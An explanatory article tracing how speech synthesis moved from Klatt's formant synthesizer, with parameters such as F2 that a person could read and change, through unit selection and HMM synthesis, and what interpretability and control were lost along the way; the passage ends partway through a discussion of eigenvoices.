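# What interpretability and control were lost when speech synthesis became neural

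## What do interpretability and control mean for a speech synthesizer?

Speech synthesis is the artificial production of human speech, today nearly always by computer. Text-to-speech systems, the most familiar kind, turn written words into sound. They make announcements in airports, read screens aloud to blind users and speak for people who have lost their voices.

Many of the synthesizers on sale in the 1980s were formant synthesizers, programs that compute speech from a list of numbers describing the voice and the mouth. A user can move the vowel of "boot" towards the vowel of "beet" mainly by changing one of these numbers, F2, the frequency of the second resonance of the vocal tract (the airway between the vocal folds and the lips). Raising F2 from roughly 900 hertz to roughly 2,000 changes the vowel, and setting it to 1,300 gives something in between.

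Nobody can do this with gpt-4o-mini-tts, a neural text-to-speech model from the AI company OpenAI. OpenAI's guide *Text to speech* says a written prompt can influence aspects of speech including accent, emotional range, intonation, impressions, speed, tone and whispering. A request has fields for the voice and for instructions in ordinary words, but none for F2. A user can swap one vowel for another by writing "beet" instead of "boot", but that gives them no way to ask for a vowel a third of the way from "boot" to "beet".

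Neural systems sound far better than formant synthesizers did, and for most users that is probably enough. Whether anyone lost something in the change depends on what they wanted to do with the voice, and on the difference between control and interpretability, which are easy to confuse.

### How speech is made and described

Phoneticians usually describe speech with the source-filter model, in which a source in the throat or mouth produces a raw sound and the airway shapes it. Oxford University Phonetics Laboratory's *The Source-Filter Model of Speech Production* distinguishes two main kinds of source: vibration of the vocal folds, as in vowels, and turbulence from air rushing through a narrow gap, as in "s". A "z" uses both at once.

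The fundamental frequency, or F0, is the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate. Listeners hear this rate, measured in hertz (cycles per second), as pitch. F0 typically averages 125 hertz for a man, 220 for a woman and 300 for a child. In normal speech, a speaker's F0 varies over an octave or more, for instance between 80 and 160 hertz. The vibration also produces energy at multiples of F0, and this energy gets weaker at higher frequencies.

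The vocal tract is the filter. Imagine feeding a pure tone of frequency *f* and amplitude *A* into it at the vocal folds and measuring the amplitude *B* that comes out at the mouth. The ratio

T(*f*) = *B*/*A*

is the transfer function of the tract at that frequency. Across the range of frequencies it has several peaks, and these peaks are the formants: F1, F2, F3 and so on, counting from the lowest. Their positions depend on how wide the tract is at each point along its length, so a speaker moves them by moving the tongue, jaw and lips. The lowest two largely determine which vowel a listener hears.

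Mannell's *Source-Filter Theory* assigns F0 to the source and the formants to the filter. This is why a singer can change the note and the vowel independently. Another introduction, also titled *Source-filter Theory*, adds that the source and filter interact in real speech, but that treating them as separate is a good enough approximation for many speech technologies to rely on.

Prosody is the pitch, timing, loudness and phrasing of speech, as opposed to its words. It helps a listener tell "gray day" from "grade A". A spectrogram is a picture of sound energy with time along one axis and frequency along the other. A vowel's formants appear in it as dark bands. A mel spectrogram is a spectrogram with frequencies spaced roughly the way people perceive pitch. A vocoder turns acoustic parameters into a waveform, and a neural vocoder learns to do this from data. Copy synthesis means analysing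 a recording into parameters and resynthesizing it from those parameters, unchanged, to find out how much of the recording they preserve.

In Acoustics Today (2022), the speech researcher H. Timothy Bunnell described the main synthesis methods in order. Formant synthesis, as in the software Dennis Klatt published in 1980, computes speech from explicit source and formant values, usually set by hand-written rules. Concatenative synthesis cuts up recordings of a speaker and joins the pieces into new sentences. In statistical parametric synthesis, a statistical model trained on recordings predicts acoustic parameters, and a signal-processing vocoder turns them into sound. Neural synthesis uses neural networks for some or all of these steps. WaveNet (2016) and Tacotron were among the early systems.

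### Judging a synthesizer by ear

Developers mostly compare these systems with listening tests. In the most common test, listeners hear one sample at a time and rate it from 1 to 5, and the experimenters average the ratings into a mean opinion score (MOS). The score is easy to explain but also easy to over-interpret. In *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025) warn reviewers that the basic MOS test for "naturalness" has become saturated, and that the word is underspecified because impressions of naturalness depend on the context and the listener. They also advise against comparing scores across separate tests, so a 4.5 in one paper and a 4.3 in another should not be used to rank the two systems.

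MUSHRA, the main alternative, presents several versions of the same sentence side by side, and listeners rate each from 0 to 100. In the standard form, they also hear a labelled human recording as a reference, the same recording unlabelled, and an "anchor", a poorer version that marks the low end of the scale. *Modern Speech Synthesis for Phonetic Sciences*, by Malisz, Henter and colleagues, reports a test of this type with 20 native English speakers. Listeners rated the formant synthesizer below each rival at least 99% of the time. Copy synthesis with a good signal-processing vocoder came close to the original, with listeners rating the copy above the human recording in 5.7% of comparisons, excluding ties.

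Differences that large are convincing, but small ones are harder to interpret. Cooper and colleagues argue that no true MUSHRA test exists for text-to-speech because the field has no proper anchors. Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking MUSHRA*, collected 246,000 ratings from 492 listeners in Hindi and Tamil and found that the labelled recording biases scores in its own favour. In Hindi, the human recording averaged 84 and the best neural system 68, but when listeners compared the two blind on a scale from −3 to +3, the difference was only a tenth of a point. The Hindi anchor scored 71, above all three synthesizers.

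None of these ratings measures control. The human recording usually gets the top score, and nobody can type a new F2 into it.

### Control and interpretability

Control is a person's ability to change the output as intended. Interpretability is a person's ability to say what a quantity in the system stands for and why the system produced a given output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction for systems that write text, where interpretability explains why a prediction came about and control steers it. The two are separate in other synthesizers, but they are hard to tell apart in a formant synthesizer because the number a person reads as F2 is also the number they change.

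Requesting a whisper is an example of control without interpretability. A user of OpenAI's model can ask for one in plain words and may well get it, but can't tell from the request which of the network's internal numbers changed or what any of them represents.

Unit selection, the form of concatenative synthesis that dominated commercial voices in the late 1990s and 2000s, offered interpretability but little control. As Bunnell describes it, the program searches a large store of recorded fragments and scores each candidate on how badly it fits the linguistic context and how badly it joins its neighbour. It then picks the sequence with the lowest total score. An engineer who hears an odd vowel can look up the fragment it came from and the scores that led to the choice. But a stored waveform leaves little room for adjustment. Malisz and colleagues say that concatenative systems played little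 part in much phonetic research because they could not produce a graded series of acoustic cues on request. The exception was MBROLA, which allowed changes to pitch and duration.

Researchers who study language models have also found that interpretability and control don't always go together. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where a probe, a small model trained to read a property from a network's internal activity, reads the property accurately, but pushing the network along the same direction doesn't reliably change its behaviour. The probe establishes a correlation, whereas control needs evidence from an intervention. Finding F0 in a neural synthesizer's activity would therefore not be enough to provide a pitch control. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the converse point that an edit that produces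 the desired behaviour does not show that anyone has understood the mechanism, because it may alter several features at once or work through an unintended pathway.

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) instead treats intervention as a fundamental goal of interpretability, and argues that most methods serve only understanding or only control. This seems a reasonable requirement for explanations of neural networks, since an intervention can expose a wrong explanation. It works less well as a definition of interpretability, because the engineer's explanation of the odd vowel in a unit-selection voice is correct but gives no way to change F2.

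### Five tests

"Controllable" and "interpretable" are too broad for comparing synthesizers, because a system can be good in one respect and poor in another. Five narrower tests make the comparison more precise: meaning, accuracy, independence, coverage and traceability. Accuracy and independence mostly concern control, meaning and traceability mostly concern interpretability, and coverage concerns both.

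A parameter has *meaning* if it represents a physical or linguistic quantity, such as F2 in hertz or spectral tilt, the rate at which energy falls off towards the high frequencies. Few people outside phonetics have heard of spectral tilt, but it has a formula. A number inside a trained network usually has no such meaning. Style labels fall in between. The neural system *TontaubeV1* (2026) accepts "audiobook", "conversational" and "agentic" as styles. People know roughly what conversational speech is, but it has no unit, and it is not clear what "half as conversational" would mean.

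*Accuracy* means that the value a person asks for appears in the output. Experimenters can check this directly for physical quantities. In *Speaker-independent neural formant synthesis*, Pérez Zarazaga, Malisz and colleagues (2023) multiplied a parameter such as F1 by a constant between 0.7 and 1.3 throughout an utterance, synthesized the result and used software to measure whether F1 had reached its target. Such software sometimes misses a resonance and then gets the higher ones wrong too, which makes the check less reliable. A request to "sound weary" can't be measured this way, so listeners, or another AI model standing in for them, have to judge the result. The survey *Towards Controllable Speech Synthesis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Xie, Rong and colleagues, 2024) reports that systems steered by written instructions are promising but still often miss what the user meant, so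 people have to try several times.

*Independence* means that changing one property of the speech leaves the others unchanged. Unwanted change in the others is called crosstalk. Pérez Zarazaga and colleagues looked for it by measuring every parameter again after each edit, including those they had not edited. *HiFi-Glot* (2024) describes speech scientists' need to control low-level parameters "independently and accurately". If raising F2 also makes a vowel louder, an experimenter cannot tell which change the listeners responded to. Formant parameters suit this need because, according to Bunnell, a person can change any one of them without affecting the values of the rest.

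Even when a synthesizer's parameters are independent, changing one can alter several of the listener's impressions. Xie and colleagues note that modifying pitch can also affect emotion and naturalness. Some of that effect may arise in the listener rather than from crosstalk in the synthesizer. A higher F0 often goes with excitement in human speech, so people may hear excitement in a voice whose other parameters have not changed. An edit that changes only the intended parameter can also sound odd, because real speakers rarely change one property in isolation. Pérez Zarazaga and colleagues left edited speech out of their listening test because even a faithful manipulation can produce an improbable combination of properties.

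*Coverage* means that the parameters together account for what listeners hear. The natural check is copy synthesis. If the copy sounds like the original, nothing audible was lost. That inference is fairly safe with a signal-processing vocoder but weaker with a neural one. Pérez Zarazaga and colleagues reduced speech to nine values about 86 times a second. One network turned those values into a mel spectrogram, and a neural vocoder turned the spectrogram into sound. Listeners rated the resulting copies only slightly below copies from the vocoder alone. But networks trained on many speakers have learned what speech usually sounds like and can fill in detail that the nine values lack, so the result shows only that the parameters and the networks suffice together. A stricter check would look for pairs of recordings that have the same parameter values but sound different to a listener. Each such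 pair would show that the parameters leave something out, even if the copies sound good.

*Traceability* means that a person can follow an error to its cause. A rule-based formant synthesizer converts written text to full words, then to phonetic symbols, then to parameter values, and a person can read the result of each stage. For example, "Dr." may stand for "doctor" or "drive". If "Dr. Smith" comes out as "drive Smith", a person can find the mistake in the list of words and correct the rule that caused it.

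Some neural systems keep part of this arrangement. The model in *TontaubeV1* cannot reliably classify the characters "1984" as a year or a quantity, so a separate step first writes the number out in words. A person can inspect and correct those words before synthesis, and can therefore find the cause of a misread date. If the words are right but the vowel in "eighty" still sounds wrong, the fault is in the network that makes the sound, which has no F2 value to look up.

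## What could a person read and change in a formant synthesizer?

A formant synthesizer has an F2 value that a person can look up, along with a few dozen others. One of the best-documented examples is the 1980 program by Dennis Klatt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Software for a cascade/parallel formant synthesizer* prints the program's code and equations, the permitted range of every parameter and suggested values for many English sounds. Klatt wrote the program mainly for speech perception researchers who had a laboratory computer but no special speech hardware. On one of the slower machines of the time, a two-second sentence took nearly seven minutes to compute, which was acceptable because experimenters prepared their sounds in advance.

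### The 39 parameters

The program has 39 control parameters, each with a short name and a range. These are some of the ones that users changed most:

| Name | What it sets | Range | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | rate of vocal-fold vibration | 0–500 Hz | 0 |
| AV | strength of voicing | 0–80 dB | 0 |
| AH | strength of aspiration, the breath noise in "h" | 0–80 dB | 0 |
| AF | strength of frication, the hiss in "s" | 0–80 dB | 0 |
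| F1 | frequency of the first formant | 150–900 Hz | 450 Hz |
| F2 | frequency of the second formant | 500–2,500 Hz | 1,450 Hz |
| F3 | frequency of the third formant | 1,300–3,500 Hz | 2,450 Hz |
| B1 | bandwidth of the first formant (the width of its peak) | 40–500 Hz | 50 Hz |

About half of the 39 parameters normally stay fixed for a whole sentence. Some of these concern the computer, such as the number of sound samples per second. Others, including the number of formants, describe the speaker, and Klatt set them to suit his own voice. A typical man's vocal tract is about 17 centimetres long, which puts its formants about 1,000 hertz apart on average. Five therefore fit below the program's ceiling of 5,000 hertz. A typical woman's vocal tract is 15 to 20% shorter and its formants are further apart, so Klatt suggests using four.

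Up to 20 parameters changed during a sentence, and the program read a new value for each of them every 5 milliseconds, or up to 4,000 values per second of speech. Instead of typing every value, a user could enter a few points, such as "F1 is 375 hertz at 165 milliseconds", and the computer drew straight lines between them. In Klatt's laboratory, people could also draw the curve for F1 with a pen on a graphics tablet and watch it appear on a screen.

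### From a buzz to a vowel

The program first generates a source sound. For voicing, it produces clicks at the rate F0 and smooths them into pulses like the puffs of air that pass between the vocal folds. At 10,000 samples a second, an F0 of 200 hertz means one click every 50 samples. For aspiration (noise from the larynx) and frication (noise from a narrow gap higher up), it uses random numbers, which sound like a hiss. For "s", Klatt sets frication to 60 decibels and voicing to zero. For "z", he lowers frication to 50 and adds voicing at 47.

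The source then passes through resonators, small filters that each produce one formant. Klatt arranged them in two branches. In the cascade branch, which handles voicing and aspiration, each resonator passes its output to the next, so the relative heights of the formant peaks are correct for vowels without further adjustment. In the parallel branch, which handles frication, every resonator receives the source directly through its own volume control, and the program adds the outputs. Frication needs these volume controls because noise made near the teeth mostly excites the small cavity in front of it. For "s", Klatt turns up only the sixth resonator, near 4,900 hertz. For "sh", he turns up the third through the sixth, with the third loudest.

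Each resonator computes one line of arithmetic per sample:

y(n) = A·x(n) + B·y(n−1) + C·y(n−2)

Here x(n) is the current input sample, y(n) is the output, and y(n−1) and y(n−2) are the two previous outputs. The constants come from the formant's frequency F and bandwidth BW, with T standing for the time between samples, 0.0001 seconds:

C = −exp(−2π·BW·T)

B = 2·exp(−π·BW·T)·cos(2π·F·T)

A = 1 − B − C

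Take a first formant with a bandwidth of 50 hertz, and move it from 500 to 700 hertz:

| | F1 = 500 Hz | F1 = 700 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0966 | 0.1876 |
| B | 1.8725 | 1.7815 |
| C | −0.9691 | −0.9691 |

Because the resonator feeds its own past output back in, it rings like a struck glass. A single click of height 1 sent into the 500-hertz version produces 0.097, then 0.181, 0.245 and 0.284. The output peaks, falls below zero and comes back up, completing a cycle every 20 samples, or 500 times a second. Each peak is about 73% as high as the one before. At 700 hertz, a cycle takes about 14 samples. C is the same at both frequencies because it depends only on the bandwidth, which sets how fast the ringing dies away. A keeps the gain at 1 for very low frequencies.

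A listener hears the vowel become more open, as if the speaker had lowered their jaw, while the pitch stays the same. The resulting vowel depends on F2. Klatt's values for the start of the vowel in "boat" are 540 hertz for F1 and 1,100 for F2, and for the vowel in "father" they are 700 and 1,220. So with F2 near 1,150, the vowel moves roughly from the start of the one in "boat" towards the one in "father".

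A, B and C have no names in phonetics, and a person who saw only the number 1.7815 would learn nothing about the vowel from it. But B divided by twice the square root of −C equals cos(2π·F·T), so anyone who has B and C can recover the formant frequency exactly. A user can therefore explain every number in the program between the F1 setting and the sound.

### How rules turned text into numbers

A text-to-speech system must generate its 4,000 values a second without a person drawing curves. In synthesis by rule, hand-written instructions supply those values. Acoustics Today's *Klatt's 'History of speech synthesis' Archive Part C*, a set of recordings from Klatt's 1987 review of the field, includes the first prosody synthesized by rule, by Ignatius Mattingly in 1968. Klatt's own sentence-level rules followed in 1976.

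His duration rules show how such a system works, because a person can follow them with a pencil. In a table from 1979, Klatt gives each speech sound an inherent duration and a minimum duration. For the vowel in "bet" these are 150 and 60 milliseconds. The actual duration is

minimum + (inherent − minimum) × P/100

where P starts at 100 and each rule that applies multiplies it by a percentage. A pause after the syllable lengthens the vowel (140%). A following "t", which is a voiceless consonant (made without vocal-fold vibration), shortens it (70%), while a following "d", which is voiced, lengthens it (120%). If "bet" comes last in a sentence, P is 100 × 1.4 × 0.7 = 98, and the vowel lasts 60 + 90 × 0.98 = 148 milliseconds. In "bed", P is 168 and the vowel lasts 211.

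In the middle of a phrase, the vowel loses its lengthening, and another rule shortens it to 60%. The consonant's effect also shrinks to three tenths, so a cut to 70% becomes a cut to 91%, and an increase to 120% becomes an increase to 106%.

| Vowel duration | Before a pause | Mid-phrase |
|---|---|---|
| "bet" | 148 ms | 109 ms |
| "bed" | 211 ms | 117 ms |

English speakers do something like this, and listeners use the vowel's length to tell the two words apart. The model has a minimum because a vowel can only get so short. Shortening rules reduce only the 90 milliseconds above that minimum, however many of them apply.

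Suppose a system with these rules reads "The child went to bed" and people hear "bet". An engineer checks the stages in order and finds that the words and phonetic symbols are correct, but the vowel's listed duration is 148 milliseconds. Solving for P gives (148 − 60)/90, or about 98%, which matches 140% times 70%. So the program has applied the rule for voiceless consonants to a "d". The engineer finds "d" in the wrong list and moves it, which also fixes "bad", "road" and every other word with the same fault.

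An error can also come from a missing rule. *Parameter generation and synthesis* (Dirksen, 1995) describes a rule system that prepares input for Klatt's synthesizer. For each 5-millisecond interval, the system looks up a value for every parameter and uses a default if no rule has provided one. An engineer who finds F2 stuck at the default through a whole vowel can guess that nobody wrote a rule for that case.

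Because timing was a separate stage, people could also replace it without changing the rest of the system. The manual for Festival, a speech synthesis system from the University of Edinburgh, describes several methods for setting durations, including Klatt's rules and a much cruder method that gives every sound 100 milliseconds.

A rule that someone can trace and correct may still describe speech poorly. *Statistical Tree-Based Modelling of Phonetic Segment Durations* used thousands of recorded sentences to build decision trees, which predict a sound's duration through a series of questions about the sound and its surroundings. The computer chose the questions, but a person can still read them. The trees explained over 70% of the variation in one speaker's durations and over 60% across 400 speakers. In a text-to-speech system, they gave more faithful durations than the existing hand-made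 rules.

### Sounds that no speaker could make to order

Phoneticians and psychologists also used explicit parameters to make syllables that differed in only one part of the sound, so they could find out which part makes people hear "b" rather than "d". Speakers can't produce such syllables reliably. Someone who tries to say a syllable a third of the way from "ba" to "da" will also change the loudness, pitch and length.

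The best-known early experiments predate Klatt's program by more than 20 years. At Haskins Laboratories, Alvin Liberman and colleagues used the Pattern Playback, a machine that turned spectrograms painted on a plastic belt into sound. For a study published in 1957, they painted 14 syllables with two formants each. The second formant began at a different frequency in each syllable and then moved to the same vowel. The starting frequencies were equal steps apart, but listeners heard "b" for the first few, then switched fairly abruptly to "d" and later to "g". They were also better at telling two neighbouring syllables apart when they heard them as different consonants than when they heard both as the same one.

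This result became known as categorical perception. Researchers later found that people can hear differences within a category if the task is sensitive enough, and they still disagree about how to interpret the result. But both sides could make the same series of sounds and repeat the test, which would have been difficult with recordings of a person.

Leigh Lisker and Arthur Abramson did similar work on voice onset time, the interval between the release of a consonant and the start of vocal-fold vibration. In English this is the main difference between "ba" and "pa" at the start of a word. They synthesized series in which the start of voicing ranged from 150 milliseconds before the release to 150 milliseconds after it, and played them to speakers of different languages. English speakers put the boundary between "b" and "p" at about 25 milliseconds after the release. Thai speakers divided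 the same series into three consonants, because Thai has three where English has two.

Klatt built his synthesizer with this kind of experiment in mind. To make a "pa" with a voice onset time of 45 milliseconds, a user specifies 5 milliseconds of frication followed by 40 milliseconds of aspiration, and keeps AV and F0 at zero throughout. The first pulse of voicing comes exactly when both rise above zero. The settings normally update every 5 milliseconds, but a user who needs finer timing can shorten the interval to 2 milliseconds.

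He also warned that the burst in a "p" is so short that its randomly generated noise can happen to be loud or have an odd peak in its spectrum. One syllable in the series then stands out for a reason unrelated to voice onset time, which an experimenter might easily miss. He suggested restarting the random-number generator for every syllable so that all of them contain the same noise, or making several versions of each syllable and averaging the responses.

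Voice onset time is not one of the 39 parameters. In Lisker and Abramson's syllables, the interval between release and voicing contained noise in the upper formants and very little energy in the first formant, so each step along the series changed several acoustic properties together. This was reasonable because these properties also change together in natural speech.

### Eight parameters for one "p"

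That makes the work harder for anyone who wants natural speech and not just a controlled series of sounds. Kenneth Stevens, Klatt's colleague at MIT, explained the problem in *The Contribution of Speech Synthesis to Phonetics* (1991). He uses KLSYN88, a later version of the synthesizer with more parameters for the voice. His example is /apa/, a "p" between two "ah" vowels.

The speaker makes two main movements. The lips close and open, and the vocal folds spread apart and come back together. To reproduce this, at least eight synthesizer parameters have to change. As the vocal folds spread near the end of the first vowel, they stay open for a larger share of each cycle, so the open quotient (OQ) goes up. The high frequencies of the voice weaken, so the spectral tilt (TL) also goes up. More breath noise escapes (AH), and the first formant gets wider (B1). The closing lips shift F1 and F2, and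 voicing (AV) stops. When the lips open, there is a burst of frication (AF). The formants then move towards the second vowel while the voice parameters return to their earlier values.

A user can set each of the eight separately, and so can get any one of them wrong. Someone who switches off the voicing but forgets to add aspiration gets silence where a speaker would produce a puff of breath. Nothing in the synthesizer prevents this, because the link between voicing and aspiration is in the speaker's anatomy. Other links are less obvious. The vocal folds may limit airflow, which partly determines the strength of the burst, and spreading them can also shift the lower formants. Nasal consonants are at least as awkward, because when a speaker releases an "n" into a vowel, a dip in the spectrum caused by the closed-off mouth can move by 1,000 hertz or more within a few milliseconds.

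Stevens's answer, proposed with Corine Bickley, was to control the existing parameters through a smaller set of higher-level ones. These describe the speaker's body, and include the area of the narrowest point in the mouth, the size of the opening to the nose and the distance between the vocal folds. Equations, which he calls mapping relations, convert them into the synthesizer's usual settings. For /apa/, a user would specify the movement of the lips and the vocal folds, and the equations would calculate the tilt, aspiration, bandwidth and other settings.

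In 1980, Klatt had rejected a full simulation of the mouth and throat because it needed several orders of magnitude more computation and nobody could specify its output precisely enough for perception experiments. Stevens proposed a compromise that used anatomy to choose the parameter values for a formant synthesizer, which still produced the sound. A user could still inspect those parameters.

The higher-level parameters are at least as meaningful as the lower-level ones, and they make impossible combinations less likely. This makes them unsuitable for some experiments, because a listener's response to an impossible sound can be informative. Liberman's painted syllables, for example, had only two formants, which no human vocal tract produces. An experimenter who wants to change the tilt without changing the breath noise also has to use the lower-level parameters.

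The equations also depended on knowledge that phoneticians did not yet have. Stevens lists several unknowns, including exactly where noise arises when air passes through a narrow opening, and how quickly the vocal folds start and stop vibrating around a voiceless consonant. A mistake in one of these equations would produce the wrong sound even if the user had described the mouth correctly.

### How the synthesizer does on the five tests

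Klatt's synthesizer is strongest on *meaning*, though a few of its labels are misleading. B1, B2 and B3 are supposed to be the bandwidths of formants. Klatt's recommended values for vowels are often larger than the bandwidths other researchers measured with the vocal folds closed, because he adjusted them to make up for irregularities in the voice source. He also used bandwidths to imitate the spectrum of "m" and "n", because the theoretically correct method required such fast changes at the release that the program produced a click. A B2 of 200 hertz during an "m" is therefore partly a workaround and shouldn't be read as a fact about the speaker's mouth.

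*Accuracy* is high, and a user can calculate any error. The program places clicks only on whole samples. An interval of 50 samples gives an F0 of 200 hertz and an interval of 49 gives 204, so the program cannot produce exactly 202. Klatt mentions that a listener might hear the pitch change in steps during a long, slow glide, but he did not think the problem serious enough to justify a higher sampling rate.

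The formant settings are *independent* as stored numbers, but not always in their effect on the sound. Changing F1 leaves the number stored for F2 as it was, but in the cascade branch it also changes the amplitude of every higher formant, in proportion to the square of F1's frequency. Moving F1 from 500 to 700 hertz makes the higher formants about 6 decibels stronger, which doubles their amplitude. This is strictly speaking crosstalk, but it also happens in a real vocal tract, and an experimenter who prevented it would get a less natural vowel. Klatt included a switch that lets the user send all sounds through the parallel branch instead, where each formant has its own volume control and a person can weaken F2 without changing its frequency.

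*Coverage* is harder to judge. Klatt demonstrated copy synthesis with a woman's recording of the word "string". The procedure was to match F0 to within 2 hertz, the formants to within about 5% and their peak heights to within about 2 decibels, comparing the spectra every 10 milliseconds wherever the sound changed quickly. He also added aspiration throughout the voiced part, because her voice was slightly breathy and a perfectly regular buzz sounds mechanical at a high pitch. In his experience, a copy this close is "virtually indistinguishable" from the original. He reports no listening test to support that, and the program leaves out everything above 5,000 hertz.

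Even so, his experience suggests that the parameters could produce much better speech than the rules ever did. Klatt advised starting from a recording, because an utterance built from theory alone often sounded unnatural and was barely intelligible. Listeners' poor ratings of rule-driven formant synthesis therefore reflect the rules as well as the parameters. The rules already worked well for isolated syllables. Trained phoneticians who were new to synthetic speech identified more than 98% of the vowels and 95% of the consonants in 337 syllables that Klatt generated by rule.

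With the open quotient and tilt controls in KLSYN88, Stevens could closely match the vowels of quite different speakers up to about 4,000 hertz. One woman's vowel needed an open quotient of 70%, and one man's needed 30%. Some voices also needed another resonance to account for the windpipe. Covering more voices with this design means setting more numbers, which makes the problem of /apa/ worse.

*Traceability* is close to complete within the program. A person can follow any sample of sound back through the resonators to a parameter value, and from there to the rule or table that supplied it, but the program contains no explanation for the values in the table. If the vowel in "bat" sounds wrong for a particular speaker, an engineer can find that its F2 starts at 1,660 hertz. Klatt arrived at that number by recording himself saying a large set of syllables and adjusting the values by trial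 and error until the spectra matched.

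## Was control already shrinking before neural networks?

Control had already shrunk before neural networks, though not steadily. By 2016, when WaveNet appeared, most commercial voices had gone without an F2 setting for well over a decade. Their developers had replaced hand-set values like Klatt's with recordings of real speakers. They first replayed pieces of the recordings, and later also fitted statistical models to them. Speech became more natural, and developers no longer had to find the F2 of "bat" by trial and error.

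### Choosing from recordings

CHATR, a system from the ATR research laboratories near Kyoto, helped to establish unit selection, which looks for the sequence of recorded pieces with the lowest total cost. As Hunt and Black (1996), in *Unit Selection in a Concatenative Speech Synthesis System*, describe it, the last stage of the program receives a list of speech sounds, each with a desired pitch, duration and power. These look like controls, but the program treats them as preferences. For a wanted sound t and a recorded sound u, it computes a target cost:

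C(t, u) = w₁C₁(t, u) + w₂C₂(t, u) + … + wₚCₚ(t, u)

Each term measures one mismatch, for example in pitch or in the neighbouring consonant, and each w is the weight on a term. CHATR used between 20 and 30 terms. A second cost measures how much the spectrum, power and pitch jump where two pieces meet, and it is zero for pieces that were adjacent in the recording.

Suppose a user wants the vowel in "bet" at 200 hertz, and the speaker recorded it at 185 and at 208. The program may well choose the 185 hertz recording because it joins more smoothly. Signal processing could then raise the pitch, but Hunt and Black wanted to use as little of it as possible because larger changes made the speech sound worse. Clark, Richmond and King (2007) also describe unit selection as a way to avoid the unnaturalness that signal processing introduces. The method sounded good largely because it left the recordings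 alone, so more control would have made the speech sound somewhat worse.

The list of preferences did not include F2. To repeat Liberman's experiment, a researcher would have needed recordings of all 14 syllables, which no speaker can produce reliably. Speaking style was similarly limited. Zen, Tokuda and Black note in their 2009 review, *Statistical Parametric Speech Synthesis*, that a unit-selection voice keeps the style of its recordings. IBM recorded several styles for one system, but such large databases were difficult and expensive to make.

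### Averaging the recordings

Statistical parametric synthesis stores a summary of the recordings rather than the sound itself. Its usual model was the hidden Markov model (HMM), which represents each speech sound as a short chain of states, often five. Each state stores the typical values of the acoustic parameters during one part of the sound. The states are "hidden" because nobody marks their boundaries in the recordings, so the training program has to infer them.

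Training starts with a vocoder, which analyses the recordings every 5 milliseconds. In King's *A beginners' guide to statistical parametric speech synthesis* (2010), a typical analysis produces 40 to 60 numbers for the shape of the spectrum, one for F0 and five for the noise in the voice. For each state, the program learns the mean and variance of every number and of its rate of change. Each sound has a label that describes its surroundings in such detail that almost every label occurs only once. The program therefore uses decision trees to pool similar cases, with separate trees for the spectrum, the excitation (the source sound) and the duration.

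To read a new sentence aloud, the system then does the following:

1. It converts the text into speech sounds and labels each one with its neighbours, stress, position in the phrase and so on.
2. It follows the decision trees from each label to the stored states and joins these into one long chain.
3. It sets the length of each state, normally to the mean length it learned.
4. It generates a value for every vocoder parameter at every 5-millisecond frame.
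5. It sends these values to the vocoder, which produces the sound.

The fourth step takes some arithmetic. If the system simply used the mean of each state, every parameter would stay flat and then jump at the next state. Instead it looks for values c that fit both the learned means μ and the learned rates of change δ, by minimizing

Σ (cₜ − μₜ)²/σₜ² + Σ (Δcₜ − δₜ)²/sₜ²

where Δcₜ is the change from one frame to the next, and σ² and s² are the variances. Take a parameter with a mean of 0 for two frames and 10 for the next two, an expected change of zero throughout, and equal variances. The jump from 0 to 10 becomes 1.4, 2.9, 7.1, 8.6.

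The result is smooth, but it never reaches 0 or 10. Editing a stored mean won't produce exactly that value in the speech, and it will also change the neighbouring frames. Editing the finished curve after the fourth step is safer.

King explains that averaging also makes speech sound muffled, because pooling many slightly different frames widens the formants and flattens the spectrum. Zen and colleagues report that an HMM system did better than its rivals in listening tests in 2005 and 2006, when all the teams built voices from the same recordings. But they also say that supporters of the HMM method thought the best unit-selection speech was better than the best HMM speech.

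Control became more flexible because the vocoder receives F0, spectrum and timing separately. A user can raise F0 by 20%, for example, without changing the vowels or their lengths. Unit selection could do this only with the signal processing its developers were trying to avoid.

### The spectrum without formants

F2 did not come back with F0. Most HMM systems described the spectrum with mel-cepstral coefficients, which build its shape out of cosine waves:

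log |H(ω)| = c₀ + c₁ cos ω + c₂ cos 2ω + c₃ cos 3ω + …

Here |H(ω)| is the strength of the filter, and ω runs from 0 at the lowest frequency to π at the highest, on a scale close to that of hearing. A person can make some sense of the first two coefficients, because c₀ sets the overall level and c₁ tilts the spectrum towards the low or high frequencies. Raising c₂ lifts both ends and lowers the middle, and the later coefficients add finer and finer ripples. Moving F2 from 1,450 to 1,700 hertz means lowering the curve near the first frequency and raising it near the second. Because every coefficient affects the whole spectrum, this takes coordinated changes to many coefficients, which nobody makes by hand.

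Some systems used line spectral pairs, which are closer to phonetics. These are frequencies in ascending order, and two that lie close together usually mark a formant. But there might be 40 of them, and none is permanently assigned to the second formant. An edit that puts two out of order can also make the vocoder's filter unstable.

Statistical methods did not strictly require this change. King says that the vocoder could in principle be "something like a formant synthesiser", provided that a computer could extract its parameters from recordings and that they behaved well when averaged. Formants make both conditions hard to meet. If the software mistakes F3 for F2 in some frames, the average will be a resonance that the speaker never produced. Mel-cepstral coefficients avoid this error because extracting them doesn't require identifying individual resonances.

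### Directions and labels

Researchers soon looked for a few convenient controls over all these numbers. Shichiri, Sawabe and colleagues (2002), in *Eigenvoices for HMM-based speech synthesis*, borrowed one method from speech recognition. It starts with a separate model for each of several speakers. The program strings all the means in one speaker's model into a single list, which can run to hundreds of thousands of numbers. Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which the speakers' lists differ most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining difference, and so on. These directions are the eigenvoices. In the notation of Kazumi, Nankaku and Tokuda (2010), in *Factor Analyzed Voice Models for HMM-based Speech Synthesis*, a new voice is

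μ̂ = μ̄ + λ₁e₁ + λ₂e₂ + … + λ_L e_L

where μ̄ is the average voice, each e is an eigenvoice and each λ is a weight that the user can set.

Researchers hoped that users could define a voice by setting a few of these weights, according to a project summary in KAKEN, a Japanese database of publicly funded research. Users could do this, but they had trouble predicting how the voice would sound. Zen and colleagues say that usually none of the directions has a specific physical meaning. If the speakers include both men and women, for instance, the first direction might combine a higher F0, wider formant spacing and more breath noise, because these differ together among the speakers. Ohta, Ohtani and colleagues had the same difficulty with software that changes one person's recorded voice into another's (*Regression approaches to voice quality controll based on one-to-many eigenvoice conversion*,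 2007).

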